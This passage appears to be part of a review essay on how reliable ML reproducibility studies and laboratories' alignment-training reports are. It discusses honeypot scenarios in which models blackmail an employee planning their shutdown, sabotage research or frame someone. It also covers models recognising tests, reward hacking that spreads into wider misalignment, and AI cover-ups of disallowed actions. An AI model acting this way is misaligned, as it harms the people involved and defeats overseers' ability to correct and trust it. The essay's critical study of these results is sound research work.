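Some of the reported errors were real. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long. Authors confirmed several of the errors and began corrections. Other supposed falsifications were wrong.

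### How far to trust the verdicts

An automated judge graded each logbook, and the scoring encouraged quantity. Hugging Face's (2026) rules awarded two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim and one for a toy-scale reproduction. Participants could replace a paper's language model with a similar open one and still get full marks, unless the model was the paper's contribution. In *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face instructed agents to use toy experiments only when the real setup was unavailable or infeasible, and to label them as such.

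Someone counted the public records again and posted the results in a comment to ProCreations, the second-place participant. The top two participants submitted 363 and 352 logbooks, or nearly 20 a day each. One language model, GLM-5.2, judged every logbook. On 405 claims from 240 papers, it accepted both one participant's verification and another's falsification. ProCreations had 267 successful falsifications, and 142 of them were of claims that had a verdict of verified in another logbook.

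Both verdicts could follow from sound readings of the evidence. One disputed claim was that a mathematical statement held for a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 and found that the statement failed there. Another participant tested smaller values, where it held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both verdicts, which, according to the comment, describe the logbook rather than the paper.

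Some logbooks did not test the paper's claim. One paper proposed a way for language models to process long texts in segments. To test it, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems from MATH-500, twice each. The model got 30% right, which is not evidence about the paper's method. In another logbook, JIghomena defended the same kind of test as a faithful proxy, arguing that most ICML papers on language models claim better accuracy, reasoning or efficiency. JIghomena expected only toy-scale points for these tests, so the scoring rules may have limited their effect on the results, but such logbooks still inflate the number of attempts.

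The challenge also mostly didn't test whether papers had used strong enough baselines, because participants earned points for confirming or refuting a paper's claims, not for building stronger baselines.

### How well agents copy a figure

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI agents replicate results, not how reliable the papers are. Its task set, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science. An agent gets the paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour on a seventh of a high-end graphics processor to produce that figure from its own experiments. If the original experiment is too large, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

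A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 1 on five criteria: resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget, and honesty. The team trained a 27-billion-parameter agent, Faraday, to direct the coding agent Codex. Faraday outscored both Codex alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of machine learning tasks of the kind it had trained on and on 60% of the science tasks held out from training. On the held-out tasks, it led Claude by an average of 6% and Codex by 8%.

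Training against a judge can teach an agent to score well with that judge without doing better work, so Faraday's lead over Codex needs outside support. Human experts provide some, since they also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge rated it higher. The team also tried improving Codex's prompt, which closed only a little of the gap. This is a useful check on the baseline, although improving a prompt takes much less effort than training Faraday.

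Replica does not measure how often papers can be reproduced. A low score may mean that the agent failed, that an hour was too short or that the paper left out a detail. The scoring also treats the published figure as correct, so an agent that perfectly reproduced a chart with an untuned baseline would get full marks for resemblance. Agents like these could make equal-tuning comparisons much less work, but only if someone asks them to tune the baseline.

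### What gets re-tested and what gets published

Critics tend to study fields they already suspect, which makes failure look more common than it is. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched whole conference proceedings, so they did not pick out the worst papers. But they chose their field after others had reported weak baselines in recommendation and in the related field of document search, where such complaints go back to 2009. Their results are therefore weak evidence about fields that nobody had reason to doubt.

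Other forms of selection also hide failures. Papers without usable code or data are rarely re-evaluated, as with 11 of the 18 recommender papers. A team that fails to reproduce a result may blame itself and move on, or may find nowhere to publish. *Position* (2025) argues that flawed papers waste later researchers' time and draw attention away from more careful work, and calls on machine learning conferences to create a track for refutations and critiques. The ML Reproducibility Challenge (2026) already provides an outlet for re-runs and has become an official track of the NeurIPS conference. It accepted 16 papers this year, compared with the thousands of new papers at such conferences.

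Successful re-runs can be hard to publish too, because they add little new information. Suppose teams re-test 100 claims and 40 fail. If they publish half the failures and all the confirmations, the published failure rate is 25%. If they publish half the failures but only a tenth of the confirmations, it is 77%. Nobody has measured these publication rates for machine learning, so the published failure rate can't be corrected for them.

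*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) examined a random sample of 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, which avoids the problem of choosing which papers to test. An AI agent compared each paper with its code. It found code for 87 papers, but it could locate the code behind every result it traced for only 8%. It also reported 609 discrepancies, and eleven researchers checked 120 of them. They judged 10% of those to be wrong or trivial, so most of the agent's findings are probably sound. However, the agent did not re-tune any baselines.

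As of December 2026, no study has re-tested a random sample of data-efficiency claims with equal tuning, so the share that would survive is unknown. A sample of 100 would estimate it to within about 10 percentage points. Cost is one obstacle. 机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that fully re-running one of its 105 ICML papers costs a median of $8,900, but that 17 would cost more than $100,000 each, including one at nearly $2.2 million. Re-running all 105 once would cost more than $3.5 million, without testing a second setting for any baseline. Small image benchmarks are far cheaper to re-test, which may be one reason so much of the careful evidence comes from them.

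## Laboratories' own reports on alignment training, and how far to trust them

In 2026, Anthropic reported that 3 million tokens of training text improved a Claude model's behaviour on the company's tests as much as 85 million tokens of text resembling those tests. Outsiders cannot re-run this experiment because Anthropic does not release Claude's weights. The smaller dataset also improved behaviour in a separate audit, and that finding is better supported than the 28-fold reduction in data.

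### Training on the test and training on advice

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied three honeypots, fictional scenarios where a model working on its own can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the model learns from company emails that an employee who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could try blackmail. The other two offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

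The team first trained the model on about 10,000 machine-written transcripts in which the AI refused to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. This lowered the misbehavior rate only to 15%. The team then had Claude write new answers under extra instructions, such as to respect established rules and be open about uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers contained more ethical reasoning, and the rate fell to about 3%. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the improvement.

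In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much capacity automated defences should be able to cut without human approval. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
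|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, refusals only | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, answers written under extra instructions | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of behaviour. Honeypot training did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

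Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That fits the honeypot results and is a reason not to expect too much from the advice data. But the post is about research priorities and does not re-test that data.

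### What the factor of 28 compares

The factor of 28 is 85 million tokens divided by 3 million. However, 29 million tokens of the honeypot data had brought the rate down to about 3%. If the test cannot reliably distinguish 3% from 1%, the saving is only about tenfold. Elsewhere in the post, Kutasov and colleagues treat a difference between 1% and 2% as within the error bars. The saving could also be larger than 28-fold, since they report only one size of advice dataset and a smaller one might have been enough.

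A bigger problem is that the two datasets differ in how Claude wrote the answers as well as in their subject. When the team skipped the final rewrite of the advice answers, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases, hardly less than with no extra training. The post doesn't describe a honeypot dataset whose answers were rewritten in the same way. Much of the reduction in data could therefore come from better answers rather than from the switch to advice.

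The test of rewriting is better controlled, because the team changed only one step. Kutasov and colleagues call the result a 19-fold reduction, from 19% to about 1%. When the final rate is this close to zero, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. If the true rate after rewriting were 2%, the reduction would be less than tenfold.

The saving is also in tokens, not human labels. Claude wrote both datasets, and each advice answer took several rounds of generation. The audit result probably matters more to a developer than the saving, because nobody can write training scenarios for every situation a model will encounter.

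### Constitution documents and stories

In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on machine-written documents about the constitution, styled as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. The documents and stories about well-behaved AIs together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

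Blackmail kept falling as the team increased the documents to 350 million tokens. This is close to a learning curve, although the smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones. The documents contained over a hundred times as many tokens as the advice data, and more misbehaviour remained after training on them, but the two experiments differed in their starting points and tests.

The baseline in the first story experiment skipped the document stage, so it cannot show whether the content mattered or whether any text about AI behaviour would have helped. An experiment at OpenAI suggests this concern is real. It re-tested a claim from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that training on documents about well-behaved AIs improves a model's behaviour, and that doing so only in the last 10% of a base model's training brings most of the benefit.

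OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three copies of a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens about AIs that behave well, another on as much text about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then learned mathematics and coding by reinforcement learning, without safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In chat tests, the two sets of documents raised the average score by similar amounts, but the copy trained on good examples did better on blackmail. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

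The original gain therefore held on tests close to the training data, but not on the agent tests. OpenAI's experiment does not refute the Anthropic result, because it trained only one model per condition and used documents that were not about a constitution. It does show that a fair baseline needs an equal amount of other text about AI.

### Re-tests on open models

Constitution documents have also reduced blackmail in an open model with 120 billion parameters. This effect lasted through later fine-tuning, although gains on tests that put the model under pressure did not.

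*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested document training on a harder problem, which is that models that learn to cheat on coding tests can also behave badly in unrelated situations. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B on 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented such cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

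A short instruction in the training prompts telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could link cheating to an ethical outlook the model had not previously associated with it. They suggest that documents create new associations more easily than they override old ones. Their result shows that a model's statements about its values can be poor evidence of how later training will affect it. It does not contradict Kutasov and colleagues, who say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat.

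Re-tests can also disagree with each other. The training-prompt instruction had worked in an earlier Anthropic study. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the UK AI Security Institute repeated that study on open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Jose and Stastny found a clear benefit from the instruction, but they report that the institute's team found no measurable one.

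### Why these claims are harder to check than image benchmarks

Alignment has no agreed measure, and two reasonable tests can give opposite results. Researchers who re-test image classifiers can agree to measure accuracy, although few-shot rankings changed when the test images came from a different field. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested the open model gpt-oss-20b before and after training on three versions of a constitution. Neither the original model nor any trained version ever blackmailed, so that test could not show an improvement. On another test, subtly misaligned answers rose from 1% to between 15% and 40.5%, though these figures include answers flagged as politically sensitive.

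Models may also recognise a published test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran blackmail and espionage scenarios 48 times on four commercial models and saw no harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 4's old rate of 22% would have produced about ten. The paper's explanation is that the scenarios have been public for so long that developers now train models to refuse them. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda attributes Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests to the model recognising that it was being tested. Its training on honeypots may have made the tests easier to recognise.

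Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. Newer models will be harder to check. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. A model might therefore recognise a test without leaving any written sign of it.

Even a team with the right instructions may not be able to recreate the training data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) had Gemini and Claude generate examples from identical instructions and tasks. Models trained on Gemini's examples leaked confidential information in 15.5% of tests, and those trained on Claude's in 11.0%, compared with 4.6% at baseline. An outside team that used a different model to write advice data could fail to reproduce Anthropic's result even if it is correct.

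Training runs are expensive, so researchers often do only a few, and results can differ between random seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes models misbehave more widely. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested did so consistently across seeds.

Some alignment methods are much easier to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The team measured progress on public benchmarks, then checked the best methods on a held-out benchmark, in separate audits and on larger models. The agents' methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers,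 who had up to eight hours each. The researchers' results are a useful baseline, but the two groups had equal tuning only if the agents' search was similarly limited.

### Reasons for more trust

Large effects are less likely to be tuning artefacts. Suppose the honeypot rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest rate among 50 equally good runs would then be about 7 points below the average, which is enough to explain the drop from 22% to 15%. A drop to 3% would need a standard deviation of more than 8 points to be explained this way.

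Variation that large is possible, since the four document-trained runs by Jose and Stastny were spread about that widely. Those runs involved reinforcement learning, though, which may be less stable than the fine-tuning used for the honeypot data. Luck is less likely to explain the Anthropic results because the larger honeypot dataset and the advice dataset also gave low rates. But repeated successes would not rule out a shared flaw, such as a test that the trained models recognise.

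Developers also suffer some of the consequences when a method fails in use. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic has applied their techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the company has more at stake than a team that only publishes a benchmark score. But it also has a commercial interest in appearing safe, and it can correct only the failures it notices. Some failures do get noticed, and Lindsey mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real computer systems, as well as attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

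Both companies have also published unfavourable results. Anthropic reported that honeypot training did not carry over to its audit, and OpenAI reported that its documents did not help in agent tests. This makes selective reporting less of a worry, although outsiders cannot know what either company left unpublished.

### How much to discount a reported saving

A reader can combine a reported saving with what similar methods usually achieve. The numbers here are illustrative. It is easiest to work with the base-10 logarithm of the saving, so that a tenfold saving becomes 1 and no saving becomes 0. Let y be the reported value and e its standard error. Before reading the report, the reader expects a value around m, with a standard deviation of s. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is

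m + (y − m)·s²/(s² + e²)

Suppose a developer reports a tenfold saving, so y = 1, with an error of 0.3, or about a factor of 2 either way. The reader's prior is centred on m = 0.1, a saving of about 1.26-fold, with a spread of s = 0.3. The report and the prior then get equal weight, and the estimate is 0.55, or about 3.5-fold. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
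| None | 3.5× |
| Error doubled to 0.6 | 1.9× |
| Prior spread halved to 0.15 | 1.9× |
| Prior spread doubled to 0.6 | 6.6× |
| Prior centre raised to 0.3, a twofold saving | 4.5× |

The estimate depends most on the ratio of the prior's spread to the report's error. When the error is large, the reported figure has little effect on the estimate. With an error of 0.6, a reported 28-fold saving gives an estimate of 2.3-fold, compared with 1.9-fold for a reported tenfold saving.

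Developers can reduce the error by using more seeds and dataset sizes, but the prior is a matter of judgement. A prior with a spread of 0.3 implies that only about 1 method in 8,600 saves a factor of 16 or more. Yet FixMatch saved that much against Mean Teacher on CIFAR-10, with both methods run in the same code. A prior that allowed for rare large savings would discount a well-measured large claim less. However, many few-shot and metric-learning gains were close to zero when re-evaluated. It is also unclear whether these image methods are a good guide to alignment training.

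The formula also assumes that reports are as likely to be too low as too high, but neglected baselines mostly inflate them. If reports of this kind are typically twice the true saving, subtracting 0.3 from y before applying the formula corrects for this. With the original error of 0.3, the estimate for the tenfold claim is then 2.5-fold.

### Questions to ask about a claimed saving

For the comparison between advice and honeypot data, *Teaching Claude Why* answers some of the important questions:

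| Question | Answer in the post |
|---|---|
| Did both methods start from the same model? | Yes, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Did both get equal tuning? | Apparently not. The team tried eight sets of extra instructions for the honeypot answers but describes rewriting only the advice answers |
| Does the method beat the same amount of randomly chosen data? | No such baseline described |
| Does it beat putting the same guidance in the prompt? | No such baseline described |
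| Is there a full learning curve? | No. There are two sizes for the best honeypot data and one for advice |
| How many seeds did each result use? | Not stated |
| Did the model improve in audits unlike its training data? | Yes, in a broader automated audit |

The two missing baselines matter because simple alternatives often do well. Random selection beat a more elaborate way of choosing preference pairs in most comparisons that used answers from a single model. In the experiment by Jose and Stastny, one short instruction during training achieved what 200 million tokens of documents did not.

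An outside team could answer most of these questions using an open model, since Kutasov and colleagues published many of the prompts they used to generate data. The team would need to choose a model that still fails the honeypots, rewrite the answers in both datasets, and train on several sizes of each with several seeds. That would show how much of the reduction in data comes from the advice and how much from the rewriting.
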